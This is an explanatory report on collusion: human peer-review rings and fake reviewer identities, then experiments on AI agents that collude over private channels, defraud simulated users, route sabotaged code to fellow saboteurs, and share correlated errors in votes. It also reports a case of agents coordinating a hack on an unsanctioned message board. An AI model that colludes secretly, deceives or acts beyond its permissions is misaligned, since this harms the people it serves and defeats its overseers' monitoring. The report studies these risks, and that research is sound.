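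Littman relied on the conference's organisers, who had investigated the ring. He did not name the conference, so outsiders can't check the details. Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'* reported that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices. After Littman's article appeared, many more scholars got in touch to describe what they had seen, including some in other parts of computer science.

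A dishonest author can also work without partners by inventing a reviewer. This problem first appeared at journals, many of which let authors suggest reviewers. Some authors supplied email addresses that they controlled. *The peer-review scam*, a 2014 article in *Nature* by Ferguson, Marcus and Oransky, describes such cases.

Conferences don't usually let authors suggest reviewers, but many recruit reviewers through open online forms. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, report on investigations by OpenReview, a non-profit platform that more than 2,000 conferences and workshops use to manage their reviews. In 2024 and 2025, its staff found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. The people behind these profiles had impersonated other researchers, listing those researchers' publications, and tried to get assigned to review papers they had written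 under their real names.

The organisers had checked whether each listed researcher was qualified, but not whether that researcher was the person signing up. OpenReview had verified an email address for each of the 94 profiles, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities. This showed only that somebody controlled each address, and universities often let members and visitors create extra addresses, which can resemble another person's name.

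Creating false reviewers is a Sybil attack, and some people created more than one to improve their chances. Many conferences reuse the previous year's reviewer list, so a false reviewer who escapes notice once may receive invitations for years. Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to their publications through the accounts that submitted those publications. They also suggest asking established researchers to vouch for newcomers, with consequences for those who vouch for a fraud.

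### The ICLR leak

Authors normally don't know who is reviewing their papers, so they have to arrange any deal before the conference assigns reviewers. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview removed this obstacle at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. By the time ICLR learned of it on 27 November, somebody had collected and begun to circulate the details of more than 10,000 of its papers (45%).

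Reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers followed immediately. The organisers also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. Some people had apparently known about the bug since 11 November. Any score that had changed during the discussion between authors and reviewers was therefore suspect.

The organisers stopped the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair. This undid any influence people had gained through the leak, but if a ring had already placed its members as reviewers, the scores they gave before the discussion remained.

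In a later account of the conference, ICLR reported that it had investigated every case brought to it. Many of the culprits came from outside its community. It banned the members who had broken the rules and rejected their papers, but did not publish how many members it banned. The same bug did little harm at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers on language technology. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the bug came to light.

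### CABAL: from bids to scores

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference, because nobody can run the same real conference both with and without a ring. AI agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash played 140 reviewers, 92 of whom were also authors. The reviewers' research areas and publications came from the public profiles of real researchers. The 100 papers were synthetic, and the agents produced all the bids and reviews.

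Zhou and colleagues instructed roughly a fifth of the 92 authors in some runs, and roughly half in others, to collude in rings of two or three. They grouped authors only if each had written a paper close to the other's expertise, so that bids on each other's papers would look normal. Colluding agents had to place the highest possible bid on their partners' papers and review them favourably if assigned. The other agents knew nothing about the rings. For each run, the researchers did another with the same papers, reviewers and assignment rules in which every agent was honest.

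| Measure (honest run → run with rings) | About a fifth of authors collude | About half of authors collude |
|---|---|---|
| Ring members assigned to a given partner's paper | 22.7% → 64.1% | 18.3% → 62.4% |
| Partners' papers with at least one ring member as reviewer | 29.6% → 71.8% | 28.0% → 76.9% |
| Average of all scores, out of 10 | 4.34 → 4.47 | 4.34 → 4.72 |
| Reviews with a score above 5.5 | 28.2% → 30.6% | 28.2% → 34.2% |

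Ring members scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers scored the same papers. Each paper had three reviewers, so one such review adds about two thirds of a point to the average, and a ring of three could supply two such reviews. Papers that a ring member reviewed gained 0.84 to 0.89 points compared with the honest run. Scores hardly changed for papers that the ring targeted but was not assigned to review, which confirms that the ring's effect depends heavily on reviewer assignment.

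About half of the rings had instructions to be subtle and give the highest score that an honest expert might plausibly give. These rings still gave their partners a large advantage. Their scores averaged 6.3 to 6.5, compared with 4.9 or less from honest reviewers and 7.4 from rings told to promote their partners' papers strongly.

The conference as a whole changed much less. A separate AI agent had graded all the papers in advance. In the honest runs, 23 of the agent's top 30 papers were also among the 30 with the best review scores. With rings, 22 or 23 were, even when half the authors colluded. Methods that look for rings in the bids had trouble telling colluders from honest reviewers with shared interests.

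CABAL's assignment figures may be too high for a real conference, because its formula gives one step up the scale of positive bids more weight than any difference in expertise between two reviewers. The agents colluded only because they were instructed to.

### Why would strangers keep the bargain?

Older accounts of rings describe colleagues who already trust one another, but more recently reviewers have looked for partners among strangers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reproduces extracts from three public threads in which people offered to trade bids and high scores. In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of possible attempts to coordinate bids for its next conference. It said it would not assign two authors to review each other's papers if both had bid on them, and reminded members that it could reject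 papers and exclude offenders for several years.

It is not obvious why such a deal would work. Suppose Ada and Ben, who have never met, are reviewing each other's papers and have promised to inflate the scores. An author gains 10 from an inflated review, and the reviewer loses 3 because of the risk of punishment and the work of writing praise that other reviewers will believe. The table shows Ada's gain.

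| | Ben inflates his score | Ben reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Ada inflates her score | 7 | −3 |
| Ada reviews honestly | 10 | 0 |

Ada is better off by 3 if she reviews honestly, whatever Ben does. Her own paper's fate depends on Ben's review, which hers doesn't affect. The same is true for Ben. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking a deal that would benefit both. Raising the value of a good review from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change either one's incentive, because what they write still doesn't affect the review they get.

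Xing and Brian reason backwards. If each expects the other to review honestly, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper. Without bids, neither has a reason to tell a stranger which paper is theirs, or to advertise for a partner at all. The ring should therefore never form if the two deal only once.

Real conferences differ from this in ways that help a ring. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so a partner who breaks the deal can't hide it. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, which gives the pair more chances to trade. Recruitment groups also persist from one conference to the next, and members can name a partner who cheated. In the repeated version of the model, a pair can keep up the exchange if

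δ ≥ (*dπ* + *cₑ*)/*b* + *c_b*/(*ρb*)

Here δ is the weight a reviewer gives to the next round compared with this one, including the chance that the partnership lasts until then. The benefit of one inflated review is *b*, and *cₑ* is the effort of writing one. The chance of detection is *d*, and the penalty is *π*. *c_b* is what the reviewer gives up by using a bid on the partner's paper, and *ρ* is the chance that the bid leads to an assignment.

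Suppose the penalty is five times the benefit, the chance of detection is 2%, making a bid takes effort worth 2% of the benefit, and half of the bids succeed. If writing the review takes effort worth 40% of the benefit, δ must be at least 0.54 for collusion to last. If a language model cuts that effort to 8%, δ need only be 0.22, so collusion can survive in much less durable partnerships. In a simulation with 20,000 participants who differed in how much they valued acceptance and future rounds, the same drop in reviewing effort raised the share who could sustain collusion from 68% to 92%. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the 68% figure ranged from 52% to 87% when Xing and Brian varied how much participants differed in the value they placed on acceptance.

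In the model, a partnership between strangers is also fragile at the start, because one of them has to reveal a paper first and the other may be collecting evidence for the organisers. If being reported is a loss of 3 and a lasting partnership is a gain of 2.25, going first is worthwhile only if the probability that the stranger is genuine is at least 3/(3 + 2.25), or 57%.

Bids are private as well. If Ben doesn't get Ada's paper, she can't tell whether he was unlucky or never bid. She has to tolerate a few failures before giving up on him, but if she is too patient, he can stop bidding and still benefit from her reviews. In the simulated conference, the most effective rings could solve this problem by ending a partnership after three, four or five failures in a row, but no cutoff worked when papers were assigned with some randomness.

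The formula assumes that a partner who stops bidding is detected immediately, so it somewhat overstates how easy collusion would be. It also treats the group's memory of cheats as part of δ and does not model how reputations form.

### What rings of strangers would gain

Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Bidding on a partner's paper raised a reviewer's chance of being assigned it from 0.3% to 31%. The starting chance was much higher in CABAL because it had only 100 papers and its authors targeted only those closest to their expertise.

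When 5% of reviewers colluded in pairs, the chance that a colluder's paper would be accepted rose from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain was largest in rings of four, at 4.8 percentage points. Larger rings gained less, partly because their members competed for the same three reviewing places on each paper.

The most effective kind of ring displaced 70 honest papers from the roughly 1,500 that were accepted. The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the replacements were nearly as good. The harm fell on individual authors with borderline papers. Chance already plays a large part in whether such papers are accepted. In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same tenth of its submissions, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

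Both simulations use some real data, but neither uses records of actual collusion.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Xing and Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from real data | Research areas and publications of 140 researchers | Numbers of papers and reviewers, review load, acceptance rate and spread of scores |
| Simulated | Papers, bids, assignments and reviews | Papers, expertise, bids, assignments and scores |
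| Set by the researchers | Share of colluders, their orders and the weight of bids | Share of colluders, size of the inflated scores, penalties and the cost of bids |

### Why nobody knows how common rings are

Colluding reviewers can agree in private, and the traces they leave can have innocent explanations. Two specialists in a small field, for example, will often want to read each other's work. Cui and colleagues found that in the first round of AAAI's 2026 conference, its previous method would have produced 950 pairs of reviewers who had bid on and been assigned each other's papers. Some of those pairs might have been colluding, but there is no way to tell how many from the total. AAAI notes that such pairs can arise naturally.

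Outside researchers can't check for collusion themselves because conferences don't release their bids or assignment records. Published statistics don't help much either. ICLR was somewhat reassured that acceptances after the leak followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. But in Xing and Brian's simulation, dozens of papers changed places while the average quality hardly changed, so overall statistics can look normal even with a fair amount of collusion.

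The known cases give only a minimum count. OpenReview found 94 false profiles in investigations that took its staff a great deal of time, and it can't count the ones it missed. Three recruitment threads show that some people look for partners, but not whether they find them or whether the partners do what they agreed to.

### Which parts carry over to AI reviewers

Some AI reviewers can't join a ring because they have no papers of their own and don't choose what they review, so they have no favors to trade. One example is the system that AAAI used in a pilot for its 2026 conference to add AI reviews to those of its human reviewers (AAAI, *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program*, 2025). However, Gal (2026) found in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that an author acting alone can raise an AI reviewer's score by rewording the abstract.

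Rings become possible when agents both submit work and review it, as in the simulated conference of *When Reviews Gate Access*. If the agents can also choose what to review, they can favour one another, as human reviewers do by bidding on papers. They lose that choice if the system assigns the reviews. Agents that meet repeatedly can reward a partner who kept a deal and drop one who didn't, if they remember earlier rounds and can recognise each other. Without both abilities, two separate agents are like strangers who deal only once, for whom Xing and Brian's model predicts no collusion.

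Career and reputation incentives don't carry over to AI agents so easily. A researcher wants papers accepted because jobs and promotions depend on them. An agent gains from acceptance only if its instructions, its training or the rules of the system make acceptance valuable. An owner can replace a banned agent with a copy, which lowers the penalty *π* in the formula. The effort *cₑ* of writing a favourable review is also close to zero for an agent. If agents have a reason to collude, both differences make collusion easier to sustain.

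The bargain also needs no enforcement when one owner runs both agents. Ada was tempted to cheat because inflating her review hurt her and helped Ben. An owner of both agents loses 3 on each inflated review and gains 10 from it, so the owner comes out ahead even in a single round. The people behind the false profiles on OpenReview were in the same position, since they controlled both the author and the reviewer. To prevent this among agents, a conference would have to know who owns each agent, not just which papers it has submitted.

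## Do AI agents collude when they are given the chance?

An owner who controls two agents can tell them to collude. Agents that work for different owners get no such instruction, so any collusion between them has to start with the agents. There is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate against others when told to. The evidence that some do so unprompted is weaker, and most of it comes from agents' messages to one another rather than their actions. No published case appears to show AI agents forming a coalition to win a vote in a working organisation.

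### Measuring what a coalition costs

Nakamura and colleagues ran the main experiments on unprompted collusion, using their COLOSSEUM framework. A team of agents, typically six, shares one goal with a numerical score. The agents exchange messages about their skills, costs and plans, and then each acts. The latest version of the study uses three settings.

| Setting | What the agents do | What raises the team's score |
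|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | Each picks one task from a list, or skips | Doing more tasks and more important ones, with less effort and no duplicate claims |
| Hospital | Some schedule patients for their departments, and one moves supplies between hospitals | Treating patients sooner, without running out of supplies |
| Meetings | Each picks the time slots it will attend | Getting more participants into the same meetings |

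Because the score is a formula, the researchers can calculate how many points the team loses through a coalition's choices, and this loss is their basic measure of collusion. In a simplified version of the software setting, suppose a bug fix is worth 10 points to the team, a test 6, a review 3 and documentation 1. Normally Ada takes the fix, Ben the test and Cleo the review, for 19 points. But Ada and Ben privately agree to avoid the fix, which is the hardest job. Ada takes the test and Ben the documentation, while Cleo still does the review. The team gets 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 points, 9 fewer than it would have without the agreement.

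This loss is an imperfect measure of collusion because it would be the same if Ada and Ben had misread the list, and zero if they had helped themselves without lowering the team's total. The researchers therefore also compare the coalition with the rest of the team. An agent's regret is the number of extra points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If Ada and Ben could each have earned 1 more point and each of the others 4 more, the advantage is 3.

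The researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.4, rate the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Three people also rated 36 of the conversations. The AI judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single human rater did.

### A private channel and no instructions

To find out whether agents collude unprompted, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The prompt presented this channel in the same way as the public one and did not tell the pair to collude. The instructions were otherwise the same as in the comparison runs, where all agents shared one public channel. In a third setup, the instructions told the pair to maximise its own combined reward. The researchers tested 19 models, using the same ten versions of the problem each time.

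| Change from the runs with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row counts models with any rise in advantage, however small. If the private channel had no effect on what agents did, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, so 11 of 19 is little evidence of collusion.

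Across the 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the pair's advantage by an average of 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of what agents write. Even the half-point rise in the collusion rating is modest, since a rating of 2 on one of the judge's scales stands for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

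Ten versions of the problem are too few to say much about any one model, so the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini on 50. In this larger test, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it showed a large effect in the first test, and they did not repeat the larger test on any other. The result suggests that some models act on a private channel unprompted, but it does not show how many.

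Without prompting, larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones. The researchers ran only six models in all three settings to save money. Of these, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently had a low coalition advantage, even when instructed to collude.

### Does a private channel suggest collusion?

Two agents with a private channel might infer that someone expects them to act as a team. The neutral wording makes this inference less likely but can't rule it out, because the channel itself sets the pair apart from the other agents.

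A private channel also gives the pair more opportunity to talk. Two agents who exchange extra messages can avoid claiming the same task, and this alone could improve their results even if they don't intend to harm the others. The comparison runs had no second channel, so the experiment can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of extra communication. A fairer comparison would give the pair a second channel that everyone could read.

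One of the judge's scales lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the same words may get a higher rating in a private conversation than in a public one. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, and Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did.

Agents at work often have private ways to communicate, such as direct messages. If these give some agents an advantage over the others, the person running the group has reason for concern, whether or not the agents meant to collude. But the cause of the advantage matters a great deal for judging what agents are inclined to do, and the experiment did not determine it.

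### Plans and actions

Measuring collusion by the agents' messages often gives a different result from measuring it by their actions. In slides on the study, Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion: in messages only, in actions only, and in both.

| | Messages suggest collusion | Messages look innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions favour the pair** | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
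| **Actions don't favour the pair** | Attempted collusion | No sign of collusion |

The slides give two Kimi models, K2 Instruct and K2 Thinking, as examples of attempted collusion because the judge saw collusion in their messages that did not show up in their results. Other agents might have already claimed the best tasks, so the researchers let the colluding K2 Instruct agents act first, but this made no significant difference. Better tasks were still available, and the agents didn't take them. The plans seem to have failed because the agents coordinated badly, rather than because they had second thoughts.

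Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini are the examples of hidden collusion, because their pairs gained an advantage that the judge did not predict from their messages. The private channel did not change the rating for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents wrote short messages that named a task and gave a reason for choosing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rating rose, wrote longer messages and was more willing to coordinate. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect how much the agents wrote.

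Across the 19 models, the change in ratings was not clearly related to the change in advantage. The correlation was −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them, and neither differs significantly from zero. Someone who counted suspicious conversations would therefore overestimate the harm from some models and miss it in others.

A simple instruction to maximise combined reward raised the colluding pair's advantage more than instructions that explicitly encouraged deception and manipulation.

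### Aims, persuasion and networks

When agents are instructed to collude, their success depends on their position in the group. In the hospital setting, Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions three aims. The table shows the loss to the whole system, from 0 (the best possible result) to 1 (the worst).

| The coalition's aim | Coalition includes the supply manager | Coalition of departments only |
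|---|---|---|
| Gain without harming the overall result | 0.04–0.09 | About the same as with no coalition |
| Gain, whatever the harm | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Harm the system, even at its own cost | 0.16–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 for GPT models, 0.07 for Kimi K2 Instruct |

The loss was also between 0.04 and 0.09 with no coalition at all, so a coalition that included the supply manager could serve its own interests without visibly lowering the overall score. It was more successful than a coalition of departments that tried to gain quietly, with a regret of only 0.02 to 0.08 compared with 0.20 to 0.32. Control of a resource that everyone needed mattered more than the number of members.

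The effect of persuasion is less clear. In the software setting, the researchers told colluders to influence the others by misdirection, claims of authority or offers of favours. They tested this in three kinds of network: a star network, where all messages pass through one central agent; a complete network, where every agent can message every other; and a random network, where chance decides which agents are connected. The table shows the colluders' average regret without persuasion, followed by their average across the three kinds of persuasion. Lower regret is better for the colluders.

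| Model | Star | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.6 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 5.3 | 4.3 → 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2 → 3.9 | 4.3 → 6.8 | 3.6 → 5.6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 7.1 → 6.5 | 4.9 → 3.4 | 2.2 → 3.5 |

Nakamura and colleagues report that persuasion significantly reduced the colluders' regret in most networks, but the published averages show a consistent reduction only in the star network. In five of the other six cases, the colluders did worse on average when they tried to persuade. The researchers say some of these failures occurred because colluders went for the same task and got in each other's way. Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so even the star network result is uncertain.

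In the meeting setting, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. When they all repeated the same claim, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to their number in most kinds of network, while the team's score changed less. When each of them made a false claim about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the claims, but the score fell further. Belief often stayed low in the complete and star networks, where every agent was at most two steps from every other and could check what it had heard. The star network seems to have helped colluders in the other setting but hindered them here, so this evidence is not a sound basis for recommending a network shape.

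None of the three settings involves a vote. Each also ends after a single round of choices, so agents can't punish a partner who breaks a deal or build trust over time. In most of the experiments, every agent on the team ran on the same model, and teams that mix models may behave differently.

### Groups instructed to commit fraud

In COLOSSEUM, a private channel did not reliably lead agents to act against the group. Such a channel can make a much larger difference when the agents already share a harmful aim. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network in which AI agents played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters had instructions to get as much money as possible out of the users, and each could decide how to do this and whether to work with the others.

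Most of the models tested as fraudsters followed these instructions. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than the other models, but still only 0.3% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often.

Ren and colleagues measured the effect of communication by comparing simulations in which the fraudsters could share information and plan in private with simulations in which they could not. The fraudsters in this comparison ran on DeepSeek-R1.

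| | No private coordination | Private coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users who lost money | 17% | 41% |
| Private chats with users that ended in a payment | 35% | 60.2% |

Private coordination more than doubled the number of victims. The comparison covers only one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

The fraudsters deceived a smaller share of users when there were more users per fraudster. Ten fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 12% of 100 users, 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500, which is 12, 15 and 7 victims. When the researchers increased both groups tenfold, to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, the fraud spread more slowly at first. Halfway through, it had reached 7.4% of users, compared with 13% in the smaller simulation. By the end, the figures were 16.5% and 18%.

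As an evenly divided assembly grows, a bloc needs a smaller share of the votes to tip the result. The fraudsters did not benefit from scale in this way, because they had to win over each victim separately. A coalition that has to persuade other voters one by one may face the same limit, but one that only needs to tip a close vote does not.

Users running on weaker models were also defrauded more often. DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 11% of users on Qwen 2.5 32B, 4% on the larger Qwen 2.5 72B, and 1% on DeepSeek-V3 itself. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because Ren and colleagues report 11%, 12% and 15% in different parts of the paper for ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters and 100 users on the smaller Qwen model.

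An agent can do harm without a coalition. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single hostile member lowered the rate at which a group of agents reached agreement from 95% to between 83% and 86%.

### From experiments to real votes

These studies are strong evidence that agents can coordinate when told to. But developers train agents to follow instructions, so we can infer little from this about what agents would do if nobody asked them to collude.

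In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, a 2025 workshop paper, agents with an incentive to submit sabotaged code asked other saboteurs to review it 29–39% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Many real votes and reviews also reward a particular outcome, so testing agents with an incentive may be more realistic than giving them a direct order or a neutral prompt.

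The best-documented case of coordination outside such experiments is a security incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents did this. OpenAI discovered the hack only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were not trying to win a vote, so the incident is evidence of unauthorised coordination but not of capture.

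There is no known case of AI agents forming a coalition to win a real vote. The takeovers of DAOs relied on votes that people had bought, borrowed or held for customers, and dishonest coalitions of agents took over juries only in an experiment. Agents still cast few votes that matter outside experiments, so they have had little opportunity to collude. The absence of known cases would be more reassuring if agents had been voting on valuable decisions for years while somebody checked their private messages.

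## Can AI agents vote as a bloc without agreeing to?

Copies of one model may vote alike without communicating. Different models may too if they make the same mistakes, and agents that can see how others are voting may follow the majority. A bloc that forms this way can't capture a decision by itself, but a coalition that wins over one member of the bloc will probably win over many others.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

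The best-known argument for settling a question of fact by majority vote is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a family of results on how a group's accuracy depends on its size. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its main assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches certainty.

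For an odd number *n* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 agents is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Agents that are usually wrong do worse together. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time.

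Agents are independent if, on any given question, one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Different agents then make mistakes on different questions, and the others outvote them. If 101 copies of an agent always give the same answer, none of them can outvote a mistake, so the group is right only as often as a single copy, 60% of the time.

### What correlated votes are worth

Most groups fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how far two agents err together by a correlation, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. If *r* is the average correlation over all pairs, the effective number of votes is

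*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The share of wrong votes varies from one question to the next. With *n* independent agents, its variance is 1/*n* of a single agent's. If the agents' errors have correlation *r*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as reducing the number of agents to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For 101 agents with *r* = 0.3, this effective number is 101/31, so they carry about as much information as 3.3 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. With the same correlation, even a million agents carry only about as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

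This figure doesn't determine how often the majority will be right. Suppose two panels each have 101 agents, every agent is right 60% of the time, and the average correlation in both panels is 0.3.

| How the agents vote | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| On 30% of questions they all give one shared answer, which is right 60% of the time; on the rest they vote independently | 87% |
| On half of the questions each is right 87% of the time; on the other half a tempting wrong answer cuts this to 33% | 50% |

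The panel in the bottom row does worse than one of its members, because on half of the questions most of its agents choose the same wrong answer. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews the theory behind such cases. Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992 and found that strong correlation can keep a majority from becoming almost certain to be right, however large the group.

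### How often models make the same mistake

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covered 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Pairs in which both models were accurate also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

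*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72% of the questions, almost the same as the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected count of less than one if they had erred independently.

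Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which they disagreed. On a clearer task, choosing the better of two explanations, the shortfall was 8 percentage points instead of 22, but the models still gave only about 2.5 votes' worth of information.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs for which the right choice was known.

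| Panel | Average accuracy of a member | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models (the two panels above) | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

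The three models from different companies made few errors, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. A vote among them was barely more accurate than a single model. Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause. They tested one possible cause, a common method of training models on preferences, and it did not increase the correlation.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was just as high after the researchers removed the questions they suspected were affected.

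All these questions have right answers, unlike many votes on how to spend a DAO's money. Agents that follow different owners' instructions may also differ more than these models did. Still, the measurements mean that nine matching votes on a question of fact can provide little more evidence than two.

### How much a mix of models helps

The obvious remedy is to mix models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. They studied pairs of models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

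*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 6.3% of false claims. That share rises to 13.0% at a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, and to 11.1% at 0.26, their figure for models from different families. Cutting each model's error rate to 20% would help more than using models from different families, because it lowers the share to 9.8% even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

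In their experiments with 15 models, the benefit was smaller still. They used two kinds of simple classifier to estimate each model's judgement from its internal activity. Mixing families cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

Mixing strong and weak models reduces shared errors more, judging by the last row of the table from Hossain and colleagues, but the weak models also make more errors of their own. The mixed panel did worse than the three strongest models on those 400 pairs, but better on a different set about the safety of responses, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

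A majority can also outvote the models that have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found much the same across 67 models on multiple-choice tests, where at least one model was nearly always right. On some open-ended mathematics and programming problems, every model was wrong, so no voting rule could have selected a correct answer.

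### Following the majority

The agents discussed so far voted without seeing one another's choices. Agents that can see how others vote may copy them. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this with groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 under a slightly different title.

Half the agents started with one of two meaningless options, labelled with single letters, and half with the other. The program then picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. It repeated this until all the agents agreed or each had chosen about ten times. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree or rewarded for it.

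The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released in 2023 or 2024. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

For nearly all the models, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose an option:

*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

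Here *m* is the option's lead as a share of the group, so a split of 60 to 40 gives *m* = 0.2. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. At *β* = 0, the agent chooses at random. At *β* = 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split chooses the leading option about 60% of the time, so the lead stays the same on average. At *β* = 3, it chooses that option 77% of the time, and the lead grows quickly. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbours.

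For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, but larger groups need a stronger force to reach complete agreement, roughly ½ ln *N* for *N* agents. This limits how large a group can agree completely in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence is thinnest for the biggest groups, since the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo's agreement at 1,000 agents in only one run.

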